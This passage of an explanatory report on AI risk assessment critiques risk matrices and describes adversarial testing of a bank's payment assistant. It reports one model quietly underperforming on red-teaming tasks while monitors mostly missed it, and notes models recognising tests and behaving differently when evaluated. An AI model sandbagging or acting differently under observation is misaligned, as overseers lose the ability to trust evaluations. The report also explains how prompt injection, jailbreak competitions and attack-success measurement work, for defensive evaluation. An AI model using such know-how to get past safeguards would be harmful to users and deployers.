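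It would not rank green and amber risks reliably, because the conditions guarantee only the distinction between green and red. For example, a 95% chance of losing €950,000 would be green, with an expected loss of about €900,000. A 35% chance of losing €1.1 million would be amber, with an expected loss of only €385,000.

Few designers seem to have applied the result. A review of matrices in oil and gas papers, summarised in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, found that most assigned colours inconsistently and that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology make a related criticism. They argue, without a formal proof, that multiplying certainty by severity is incompatible with using a matrix coherently to make decisions. Their own score adds contributions from the columns of the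 matrix.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The two short proofs assume only that lines of equal risk fall from left to right and, for the second proof, that both scales start at zero. A bank that fears one large loss more than many small ones would draw steeper curves than Cox does, but they would still fall, so red and green cells still could not share an edge. The result that the 3×3 matrix has only one permitted colouring is more fragile, because it depends on classes of equal width. In most real matrices, including the bank's, higher classes are wider.

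Cox also treats each risk as one point with one likelihood and one severity. A commenter on the Eight to Late post objected that both are probability distributions, which cannot be multiplied like single numbers. The blog's author agreed, but replied that organisations commonly use the simple formula because the joint distribution is hard to determine. That seems a fair answer, since anyone who multiplies class numbers has already accepted the simplification.

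Another of Cox's results is that matrices have poor resolution. If somebody draws two hazards at random, a typical matrix seldom shows clearly and correctly which one is larger. Cox gives the example of a matrix that manages this for fewer than one pair in ten. The bank's four risks form six pairs. The colours distinguish none of these pairs, while the scores put four in the right order and one in the wrong order, and leave one tied. Someone who knew only which cell each risk was in could not be sure of the order of any pair, because the ranges of expected loss overlap in all six.

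The best-known result is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the severe risks on the list tend to be the unlikely ones. (In 2009 Cox took up the separate question of whether one risk makes another more likely.) The example is a 2×2 matrix in which low-low is low risk, high-high is high risk and the two mixed cells are medium. Each hazard's frequency equals a constant, *z*, minus its severity.

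In this example, both scales run from 0 to 1 with the boundary at 0.5, and each hazard's frequency and severity add up to *z* = 0.75. A hazard with a severity of 0.375 and a frequency of 0.375 falls in the low-low cell and has a risk of about 0.14. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 and a frequency of 0.65 falls in a medium cell, but its risk is only 0.065. Along the whole line, every "low" hazard has a risk above 0.125 and every "medium" hazard has a risk below it, so the matrix ranks every pair of hazards with different colours the wrong way round. If the hazards are spread evenly along the line and ties between hazards of the same colour are broken by a coin toss, the matrix ranks about 28% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for coin tosses alone.

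Negative correlation alone does not produce this reversal. The line must also pass through the low-low cell and the two medium cells, which depends on where the designer has put the boundaries. With *z* at 1.2, the hazards in the middle of the line fall in the high-high cell instead. They are the largest risks, and the matrix correctly ranks every pair with different colours.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the problem in real data. They used Canadian frequency estimates from 1987 to 1996 for twelve infections that a blood transfusion can transmit. The rarer infections tended to be more severe, with a rank correlation of −0.81, compared with −0.83 for the bank's four risks. Even so, every infection the matrix rated medium was a larger risk than every one it rated low. The researchers found medium-rated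 risks that were smaller than a low-rated one only after they added four artificial data points, generated from a curve fitted to the real ones.

They concluded that the concern is valid but has limited practical scope in these data. The test was lenient because each severity figure was a round power of ten determined by the severity class, so the data could not reveal errors caused by differences within a class. Even so, the low-risk category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000.

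### What readers take from a matrix

Cox's results concern the matrix itself, while *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments on whether people understand one, with a total of 2,699 participants in the UK. The researchers based their matrices on the UK's National Risk Register, in which each likelihood class covers probabilities five times as high as the class below.

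In the first experiment, 1,426 participants saw hypothetical flood risks in one of four formats: a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grow towards the top right, or a short text. They answered 18 questions that required comparing risks, such as which of two measures had reduced the likelihood more. They averaged 7.60 correct answers with the standard matrix and 7.21 with the text, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only the logarithmic matrix did significantly better than the text, and its average was only 7.75.

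The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels on the axes. Some participants saw classes numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Both groups had read that each level was five times as large as the one before. The average score was 7.61 out of 18 with the ordinary labels and 10.39 with the geometric ones. Participants could almost read the answers to one set of questions off the geometric labels, because those questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another. The geometric labels still had a clear advantage when Sutherland and colleagues left those questions out.

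This is strong evidence that labels from 1 to 5 mislead readers about the distances between classes. The evidence is weaker for professionals, because the participants were members of the public, most had never used a matrix, and each matrix showed only one or two risks. Even with the better labels, participants answered more than four in ten questions incorrectly.

Geometric labels would also correct most of the bank's scoring errors, provided the labels rise by the same ratios as the classes they represent. The severity classes need labels that rise tenfold: 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The likelihood classes can use 1, 5, 25 and 125, with 375 for the top class because it starts at only three times the level of the one below. The leak then scores 5,000, the payment 2,500, wrong advice 1,250 and the monitoring failure 250, which is the correct order. With labels from 1 to 625 on both axes,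 the first three would all score 625. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that such numbers could make an imprecise assessment look more precise than it is. The bank would also have little reason to use these scores instead of estimates in euros.

### A developer's score from 1 to 64

The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also develops AI models, uses a score with more factors. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe the company's framework as it applied from August 2025. For each hazard, the assessor calculates:

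Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one. Each of the other factors takes the value 0.5, 1 or 2. For example, a permanent effect scores 2 for duration and a transient one 0.5, while a hidden fault scores 2 for detectability and an easily detected one 0.5. The lowest possible score is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 and the highest is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

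The framework calls the first bracket "severity", but that bracket includes only how long the effect lasts and how quickly it begins, not the size of the harm. Suppose the bank's assessors class the leak, the largest of the bank's four risks, as very low in probability, permanent, instantaneous, hard to detect and random. It scores 1 × (2 + 2) × (1 + 2) = 12, whether the loss is €15 or €15 billion. If they class a monitoring failure, the smallest of the four risks, as low in probability, intermittent, instantaneous, hidden and random, it scores 2 × (1 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 24, twice as much as the leak.

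Simkin and colleagues argue that the exact quantity of a single risk gives little insight, because stakeholders perceive risk differently, and that the relative level across models and types of risk is much more useful. But multiplying class numbers can get the relative level wrong. The framework's template gives a disinformation hazard a score of 49 before safeguards and 5 afterwards. The published values cannot produce 49, since the highest score below 64 is 48. The template is only an illustration, but the slip suggests that readers can check little about such a score.

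Including detectability is also questionable. Krisper criticises failure mode and effects analysis, an older engineering method, for a similar factor, which can lower the score considerably without reducing the hazard. Detection helps if somebody can then stop the harm, but that benefit should appear as a lower probability or a smaller loss. Many methods leave out a separate detectability factor for this reason.

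NVIDIA's preliminary assessment, which comes before the scoring, is sounder. It rates a model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy, and takes the highest of the three ratings. The maximum depends only on the order of the levels, not on the numbers attached to them, although somebody still has to judge that a 4 for autonomy is comparable to a 4 for use. The bank's assistant would get 2 for its use in financial services, 2 for generating text, and 5 for autonomy because it acts without the user's approval, so an independent committee would have to approve it. With a human overseeing its payments, it would probably get a 4, and the head of the business unit could approve it.

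Outside criticism has focused on the risk limits that scores are meant to be checked against. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers, including NVIDIA, against 65 criteria. All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk a developer will accept, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. The study compared them with *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), where the preferred tolerance is stated as probability times severity per unit of time, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given amount of economic damage. A score out of 64 cannot be compared with such a limit because no rule converts its points into a probability and an amount of harm.

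### The case for keeping the matrix

Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, defends matrices but accepts Cox's list of limitations and adds that matrices often leave out the time period. Talbot, a practitioner whose company sells risk assessment software, argues that a matrix is meant to give a rough priority and get people talking, and that the discussion is "sometimes more useful than the actual rating". The order of the third and fourth risks on a list rarely matters if both need attention.

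Talbot illustrates this with a leaking pipe in a staff kitchen. The assessors first rate a minor injury from slipping as unlikely, then find in the incident reports that it has happened more than seven times in ten years. The rating rises from "very low" to "low", which hardly matters because calling a plumber is cheap. The exercise was useful because having to choose a likelihood class led the assessors to check the records.

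This argument gives a good reason to ask about likelihood and severity separately, but little reason to combine the answers into a score. The bank's assessors could hold the same discussion and write "class 3, class 3" beside the payment without multiplying the two numbers. Talbot also recommends using the matrix together with the expected monetary value of possible safeguards, but an organisation that can calculate that value already has a better basis for setting priorities than the score.

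The defenders and critics disagree more sharply about whether discussion produces agreement. Talbot expects independent teams to reach similar rankings if they define the risks and classes well, and complains elsewhere that critics test badly designed matrices on vaguely described risks. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, found that assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, which remained widely scattered after lengthy reflection and learning. They trace the differences to worldviews and beliefs that assessors seldom state. Their hazards came from public leisure activities and travel, so assessors at a bank with loss records might agree more. For a new kind of AI failure with no record of past losses, their result is probably a better guide than Talbot's expectation.

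A more modest use of a matrix is to sort risks for further analysis. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends using one early in a system's life as a "coarse sift", so that detailed analysis can concentrate on the most significant safety issues. The order of the amber risks doesn't matter here, but putting a large risk in a green cell is dangerous because nobody will look at it again.

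The bank can make its matrix suitable for sifting risks by changing two cells to amber. These are the green cell for losses from €1 million with a probability below 1%, and the red cell for losses from €10,000 with a probability of 75% or more. No green cell can then contain an expected loss above €10,000, and no red cell can contain one below €25,000, the cut-offs the bank used to colour its risks by size. The changed matrix also satisfies weak consistency and betweenness. The assistant's four risks all stay amber, so each goes on to closer analysis. The colours now come directly from the boundaries in per cent and euros, so the assessors can drop the scores.

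## Adversarial testing and what its results mean

The bank's 10% probability of a fraudulent payment is still based on its assessors' judgement, and nobody has tested the filter that should catch hidden instructions. The bank can get better evidence by attacking its own assistant. This is *adversarial testing*, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. Most of the field calls it red teaming. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as an interactive process in which testers learn from the system's reactions.

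A benchmark gives every system the same fixed inputs and scores the answers by the same rules. This makes systems easy to compare, but nobody follows up on a near miss. Some benchmarks now include attacks, so they overlap with adversarial testing. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents an index that combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether a model's refusals hold under common adversarial techniques.

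An audit checks a system or an organisation against stated requirements, and may use the results of adversarial tests as evidence. In a penetration test, specialists try, with permission, to break into computers and networks. A penetration tester at the bank would try to get into the payment server without a password, whereas a red team would send an email to the assistant, which already has access to the payment system.

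### How the bank sets up its test

The testers first need a *threat model*, an account of who might make the system fail, which weakness they would use and what harm would follow. CSET illustrates this with a bank vault. A red team that imitates burglars needs lockpicks, while one that imitates a con artist needs personnel files and would look suspicious carrying lockpicks. The bank's threat model for its assistant is an outsider who can send email and knows that the assistant makes payments, but cannot see its instructions or its filter. This leaves out dishonest employees, and also payments that the assistant gets wrong without any attacker.

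The testers work on a copy of the assistant with the same filter and connections, but with invented customers and no real money. If the bank also showed them the filter's rules, they would probably find more failures for the same effort, although a real outsider would not have that advantage.

Tools differ mainly in how much of the test comes ready-made. CSET looked at 23 resources, 18 of which could run tests on a system directly. Some contain a fixed set of prompts and are quick to use, while others only provide a way to run tests that the team must write itself. Over half of the 18 used an AI model to judge the answers. None explicitly supported human scoring, and CSET found nothing in the documentation about how reliable the automated scores were.

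The bank counts an attempt as successful if the assistant submits a payment order to the attacker's account. A program can check this in the log, so the bank doesn't need an AI judge. The bank fixes this definition of success in advance because a looser one, such as requiring only that the assistant treat the hidden text as a task, would produce more successes from the same emails. It also sets a budget of 300 attempts. In each attempt, the testers send a different email once to a fresh copy of the assistant.

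The report should record all these choices, the version of the assistant, and enough detail for somebody else to repeat each success, and it should grade how serious each success is. For jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards, the industry body Frontier Model Forum has proposed a grading scheme modelled on the severity scores for software flaws. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scheme scores a jailbreak by what the attacker gains, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that outside testers lack a safe and reliable way even to tell the developer about a jailbreak.

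Three of the bank's 300 emails succeed.

### People, programs and mixed teams

The bank could have people write the emails, have a program generate them, or combine the two. A program can try thousands of variants overnight. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared manual and automated attacks on the same challenges and found that automated attacks succeeded at a higher rate on most of them. Automation did best on tasks that called for systematic search or pattern matching, while people sometimes did better when a task needed a new idea.

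Human testers and automated methods miss different attacks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that human testers often miss effective inputs that look unnatural, which programs with access to a model's internals do find. Automated methods do not naturally produce some strategies that people have discovered, such as spreading an attack over several turns of a conversation, but these strategies work well across models once found.

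That is a good argument for mixed teams, provided the work is divided with care. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reports that automation can widen coverage but lacks the sense of context needed to recognise real-world harms. It proposes automating some activities, giving people AI assistance with others, and leaving the rest to people alone. At the bank, people might decide what counts as a harmful payment and invent a few dozen approaches. A program could then vary the wording, and a person would read every successful attempt and a sample of the failed ones.

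An AI tester may also hold back. OpenAI found that its model GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed on red-teaming tasks and that the company's monitors mostly missed this (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*).

### What three successes in 300 attempts show

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that produced the failure, here 3 out of 300, or 1%. Another 300 emails of the same kind would probably give a slightly different count. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, which here runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

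An attacker can send many emails. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* = 1% and 100 tries, the chance is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Using the two ends of the interval for *p* instead gives 19% and 95%. So the test doesn't establish whether a persistent attacker would usually fail or almost always succeed.

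If none of the 300 emails had succeeded, the measured success rate would be zero, but the true rate could still be higher. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time, so 1% is roughly the 95% upper bound. This bound is approximately three divided by the number of attempts.

| Successes | Measured rate | Range for the true rate (95%) | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries |
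| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 300 | 0% | Up to 1.0% | Up to 63% |
| 3 of 300 | 1% | 0.2% to 2.9% | 19% to 95% |
| 30 of 3,000 | 1% | 0.7% to 1.4% | 49% to 76% |
| 0 of 30,000 | 0% | Up to 0.01% | Up to 1% |

Even after a perfect result on 300 emails, an attacker could therefore still succeed more often than not. To bring the last column down to 1%, the bank would need 30,000 attempts with no successes.

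Repeated attempts also shrink the relative difference between systems. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards against chemical misuse at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a fourfold difference. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed would be 99.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 76% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

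The formula depends heavily on that condition. Suppose the testers had written only 30 emails and sent each one ten times, and all three successes came from the same email. The bank would then have tried 30 ideas, one of which worked at least sometimes. The interval for the share of ideas that work would run from 0.1% to 17%.

Even when the bank tests 300 different emails, an average success rate of 1% can result from quite different weaknesses. Perhaps every email has a 1% chance of working because the assistant's behaviour is partly random. An attacker who sent the same email 100 times would then have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Or perhaps one email in a hundred always works and the others never do. Resending a randomly chosen email would then not improve the attacker's chances, but an attacker who learned which emails work would succeed every time. The bank can find out which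 explanation is right by resending its three successful emails, say 50 times each.

### Who chooses the attacks

The interval accounts only for chance variation among emails that these testers might have written. Criminals' emails are not a random sample of those, because some criminals know less than the testers, some know more, and many would copy whatever had worked for someone else.

A large exercise by the nonprofit FAR.AI shows how much the choice of attacks matters. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. They tested these on the leading models of four companies, using 360 harmful requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They counted a combination as a "universal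 jailbreak" if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The models, the building blocks and the rule for success were the same in both columns. One person's experience multiplied the success rate by about 12 for Grok and 26 for Gemini. The 95% interval for the random search on Gemini would be far below 46%, because it covers only the uncertainty in the random search's success rate, not how much better an expert would do. If junior staff wrote the bank's 300 emails, the 1% result may be a poor guide to how often a professional fraudster would succeed.

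Finding no successes in 1,000 random draws puts the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.3%, so as many as 300,000 of 100 million combinations could still work. FAR.AI's own summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the result "not a certificate of safety" and instead gives the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search. The average was $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For the other two models, the estimate was at least $14,000, if such a jailbreak exists. A cost is easier to compare with an attacker's means than a success rate is, but these figures apply only to attackers who use FAR.AI's toolkit.

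### A public competition with hidden instructions

The exercise closest to the bank's problem was a public competition on Gray Swan's platform, sponsored by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by hiding instructions in material that an AI agent would read. The 41 scenarios included agents that handle email, edit software or operate a computer screen.

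An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action, which a program usually checked, and the agent's final message kept the user from noticing, which an AI model usually judged. Participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures are more useful for showing how such rates vary than for choosing a system.

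Many scenarios were vulnerable even though the success rate per attempt was low. After about 12,000 attempts, participants had broken Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The second condition would be too strict for the bank, which loses the €200,000 even if the assistant mentions the payment afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, almost twice its official success rate. The success rate also depends on the denominator, because participants could look at an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and they submitted only about 68,000. The overall rate is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

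Dziemian and colleagues warn that their rates are not real-world frequencies. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to trigger, whereas a real attacker would have to find this out. The agent also responded only once, so participants could not build up an attack over several turns. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition on the same platform that did include multi-turn attacks.

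The researchers call their results an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, but the true vulnerability seems higher. The rates average over all participants, including beginners, while a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. When the researchers took 2,679 attacks that had already worked on some model and ran them against all the models, the success rate rose to 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and to 53% for the weakest model. A criminal with a collection of proven attacks would have success rates closer to these than to the averages.

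### When two success rates can be compared

If a rival bank reports a success rate of 0.5%, its assistant is not necessarily safer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out two conditions that together make such a comparison meaningful: the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity.

A published comparison of two jailbreaking methods reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the higher rate got 392 answers to each harmful request and picked the most promising one, while the other got only one answer. Even if each answer has only a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 answers is 98%. The reported rates therefore do not show which method is better.

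Chouldechova and colleagues also put plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaking method, to an older model, Llama 2 7B. They made each request 50 times, with the model set to vary its answers a lot. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaking methods had reached 88% on the same model, also with about 50 tries per request. The two studies used different judges, so the small gap means little, but much of the apparent success of jailbreaking methods may come from repetition.

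Errors in judging can make equally vulnerable systems look different. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate is on average

measured rate = (share of real successes that the judge detects) × α + (share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts) × (1 − α)

Suppose attacks succeed in 50% of attempts on each of two systems, and a judge classifies 80% of the attempts on each system correctly. On the first system, the judge detects 90% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of the failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it detects 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones, so the measured rate is 46%. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal that the judge caused this difference, because its accuracy is the same on both systems.

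When few attempts succeed, false alarms can make up most of the counted successes. FAR.AI checked its automated judge against human labels for 600 responses. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. With these error rates, if 1% of attempts truly succeeded, the measured rate would be about 3%, and about three quarters of the counted successes would be false alarms. The bank avoids this problem because a program can check whether the assistant submitted a payment.

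Requests labeled as harmful also need to actually be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten test prompts that were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that complying would clearly break the rules in one case, be borderline in seven, and be fine in two.

Sometimes the strictness of the judges decides the ranking. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used an automated attacker on three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. Five AI models from different companies then judged every apparent success. On the two types of attack that all three models faced, the success rates were as follows:

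| Judges who had to agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one of five | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least four of five | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Opus 4.8 is the most vulnerable of the three models under the most lenient rule, but Fable 5.1 is the most vulnerable under Franco's main rule, which required four judges. Fable 5 is the least vulnerable under every rule, partly because it often returned nothing. It answered 56% of the prompts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts the models answered, one of the two types of attack, a search that adapts to the model's responses, succeeded about equally often against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 (9.7% and 10.1%). Fable 5.1 also faced a newer attacking model than the other two, so a stronger attacker may explain some of its higher rate.

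Fable 5 withstood every attack in FAR.AI's exercise, but Franco obtained 620 harmful answers from it. These results are compatible because the two exercises measured different things. FAR.AI used only fixed attacks and looked for a reusable technique that works on most requests in a dangerous field. Franco counted each harmful answer, across a much wider range of topics. Most of the 620 came from attacks that adapted to Fable 5's responses, while fixed disguises succeeded in only 0.04% of attempts.

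Comparisons between human and automated testers have similar problems. In the competition described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a human participant's attack counted only if the agent also completed the user's original task. The automated attacks did not have to meet that condition.

A bank that wants to know whether a new filter helps can avoid most of these difficulties by testing the assistant with and without it. The bank would use the same testers, budget and rule for success in both tests, and let the testers adapt to each version.

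### "The testers found nothing serious, so the system is safe"

This inference is common and has several premises, any of which may be false.

Treating a test that found nothing as evidence of safety assumes that the testers tried hard enough. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that UK AISI had jailbroken every frontier system it tested, but with very different amounts of effort. Within six months, the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. A team with one hour to spend would have broken the earlier models and might well have reported that it found nothing in the later ones. The increase is real progress, since many attackers will give up before the seventh hour, but the later models can still be broken.

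The testers must also have used the kinds of attack that matter. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, but these produced most of Franco's successes. Some of the difference in success rates comes from the counting, because one "attempt" at an adaptive search includes perhaps two dozen prompts. But two dozen independent tries at 0.04% would succeed only about 1% of the time, and the adaptive search reached 5% against Fable 5. Dziemian and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks have easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

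Anyone who relies on a "found nothing" result also assumes that the testers would have noticed a failure. If FAR.AI's judge misses 23.6% of real successes for every jailbreak, one that works on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% needed to count as "universal". The bank's rule counts only payments as successful attacks, so an email that got the assistant to reveal a customer's balance would be recorded as a failure.

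A system may also behave differently in a test, which is harder to detect. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that models had come to distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) measured this for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and found substantially more signs of test awareness in traditional evaluations than in real traffic. In simulations of ordinary use, the rates were much closer to those in real traffic, within a factor of 2.6 on all three measures.

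A test result can still be valid if the model recognises that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task itself from suspicion caused by an artificial environment. If the bank's assistant becomes wary because an email contains a payment order in white text, it will be just as wary in real use, and the test is still fair. If it becomes wary because every customer is called "Test User" and has a balance of exactly €10,000, the result may not carry over. Testers cannot rely on the model to mention its suspicion. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats such remarks as a sign that the model is aware of the test, but acknowledges that their absence is no evidence that it is unaware.

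Test results also apply only to the system that the testers attacked. In Franco's results, attacks succeeded three times as often overall against Fable 5.1 as against its predecessor, although adaptive attacks on child safety succeeded only about half as often. The bank would have to repeat its test after a model update, and probably after a change to the filter or to the assistant's permissions.

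Even if all of this holds, "safe" covers far more than the test did. An assistant that no email can trick into making a payment may still leak customer data or give wrong advice. A clean result supports, at most, a statement such as "300 attempts of this kind, by these testers, on this version, produced no payment". This is useful evidence, especially if the testers were good, but a bank should not launch the assistant based on it alone.

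A failure that testers do find is much firmer evidence. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof", which doesn't require measuring rates. One payment to an attacker's account shows that such a payment is possible, however many emails were blocked. This holds even if the emails were not a random sample or another team would have missed the weakness.

Someone still has to check that the attack really succeeded and that an actual attacker could have carried it out. An attack in the competition might depend on a detail that an outsider would not know. A success may also be hard to repeat, and many of the competition's successful attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the same model. Failed reruns lower the estimated success rate, but the attack could still work.

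The three successful emails show that the filter does not stop every hidden instruction. The bank can act on that, for instance by having a clerk approve payments, without knowing whether the success rate is 0.2% or 2.9%. It cannot replace its yearly probability of 10% with the measured 1%, because the yearly probability also depends on how many people will attack and how often they will try. If the bank improves the filter, it should test the new version with new emails, since that version may have learned to recognise only the three old ones.

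## From a test result to an estimate of harm

To turn its measured 1% success rate into a yearly probability of loss, the bank needs several estimates that it cannot get by testing the assistant.

### The steps between a weakness and a loss

A weakness leads to harm only if somebody exploits it or triggers it by accident, the target is within reach, the other defences fail, and someone suffers a loss as a result. If the bank's assistant read only internal email, outsiders could not reach it with hidden instructions. If the bank capped automatic payments at €50, the attack would hardly be worth the effort.

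The same goes for capabilities. An AI model that writes good malware adds little harm if criminals can already buy malware just as good, or if their victims can restore everything from backups.

The bank's assessors write down the steps for the fraudulent payment and put a number on each:

| Step | Estimate | Where the number comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious attempts in a year | 42 | Suspicious emails in the bank's logs, reports from other banks |
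| Chance that an attempt produces a payment order | 1% | The test with 300 emails |
| Chance that the order passes later checks | 25% | The fraud department's past record |
| Loss if it does | €200,000 | Typical size of such payments |

Each attempt then has a 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.25% chance of costing the bank money. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the probability of at least one loss in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.0025)^42, or about 10%. The assessors had already put 10% in their risk table based on judgement, but the calculation lets a colleague dispute each part of the estimate separately.

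The test's 95% interval ran from 0.2% to 2.9%. Using those two values instead of the 1% gives a yearly probability of about 2% or about 26%. Between the lower and the higher value, the payment moves from likelihood class 2 to class 4 in the bank's matrix, its score from 6 to 12, and its colour from amber to red. The expected loss rises from about €4,000 to about €53,000, and the bank's limit of €25,000 lies between them. A larger test with 30 successes in 3,000 emails would narrow the yearly probability to between 7% and 14%. The matrix score would then be 9 across the whole range, but the expected loss could still be above or below the limit.

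More testing would not improve the estimates of the other inputs, such as the number of attempts. If the true number is 10 rather than 42, the yearly probability is 2.5%, and if it is 200, the probability is 39%. The bank would probably learn more from a month of counting suspicious emails than from another month of testing its assistant.

The calculation is more dependable for choosing between safeguards. Suppose that having a clerk approve payments would cut an attack's chance of passing the later checks from 25% to 5%, while a better filter would halve the attack success rate. The clerk would lower the yearly probability from 10% to about 2%, and the filter would lower it to about 5%. The clerk would also lower it more than the filter with 10 attempts a year or with 200, so the bank can choose without knowing how many attempts criminals will make.

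### Whether a capability threshold would do

Most developers of advanced models don't estimate harm this way. Like the EU Code and California's law, their safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds that trigger certain safeguards. A reasonable argument for thresholds is that nobody knows how many groups would attempt a biological attack with an AI model's help, so any estimate of the probability would be close to a guess, whereas a laboratory can measure whether the model gives working instructions. A threshold also lets a developer act before anyone has been harmed.

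The argument is strongest when the capability is missing. If an attack requires an ability the AI model lacks, that route to harm is closed whatever the attackers want. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, accept such "arguments from inability" as grounds for a lower likelihood. These arguments hold only if the evaluation has drawn out everything the model can do, which is hard to establish.

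Above the threshold the argument is much weaker. Suppose regulators let banks launch an assistant only if less than 2% of attacks on it succeed. If 1% succeed and the later checks are the same, a bank that faces 4 attempts a year and one that faces 420 would both be allowed to launch, although their yearly probabilities of loss would be 1% and 65%. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) add in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a capability may look harmless alone but not in combination with another. A threshold also does not measure the risk, so it cannot be used to tell how much the required safeguards reduce that risk or whether they are enough.

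Setting a capability threshold still involves a judgement about the unknown probabilities. Whoever sets the limit at 2% rather than 10% has an unwritten view of how many attackers there are and how much damage they would do. A threshold is a sensible trigger for precautions when no estimate of harm is defensible, but deciding how much protection is sufficient still requires an estimate.

### Building a risk model in six steps

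A *risk model* is an explicit account of the steps from a hazard to a harm, with a probability or size for each. The bank's four-line table is a small example. Building a risk model takes a scenario and a set of numbers. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that AI researchers often develop the two separately. Murray, Barrett and colleagues, most of them at the organisation SaferAI, combine the two in a six-step method. They designed it for severe risks such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, and don't claim that it works for diffuse harms such as job losses.

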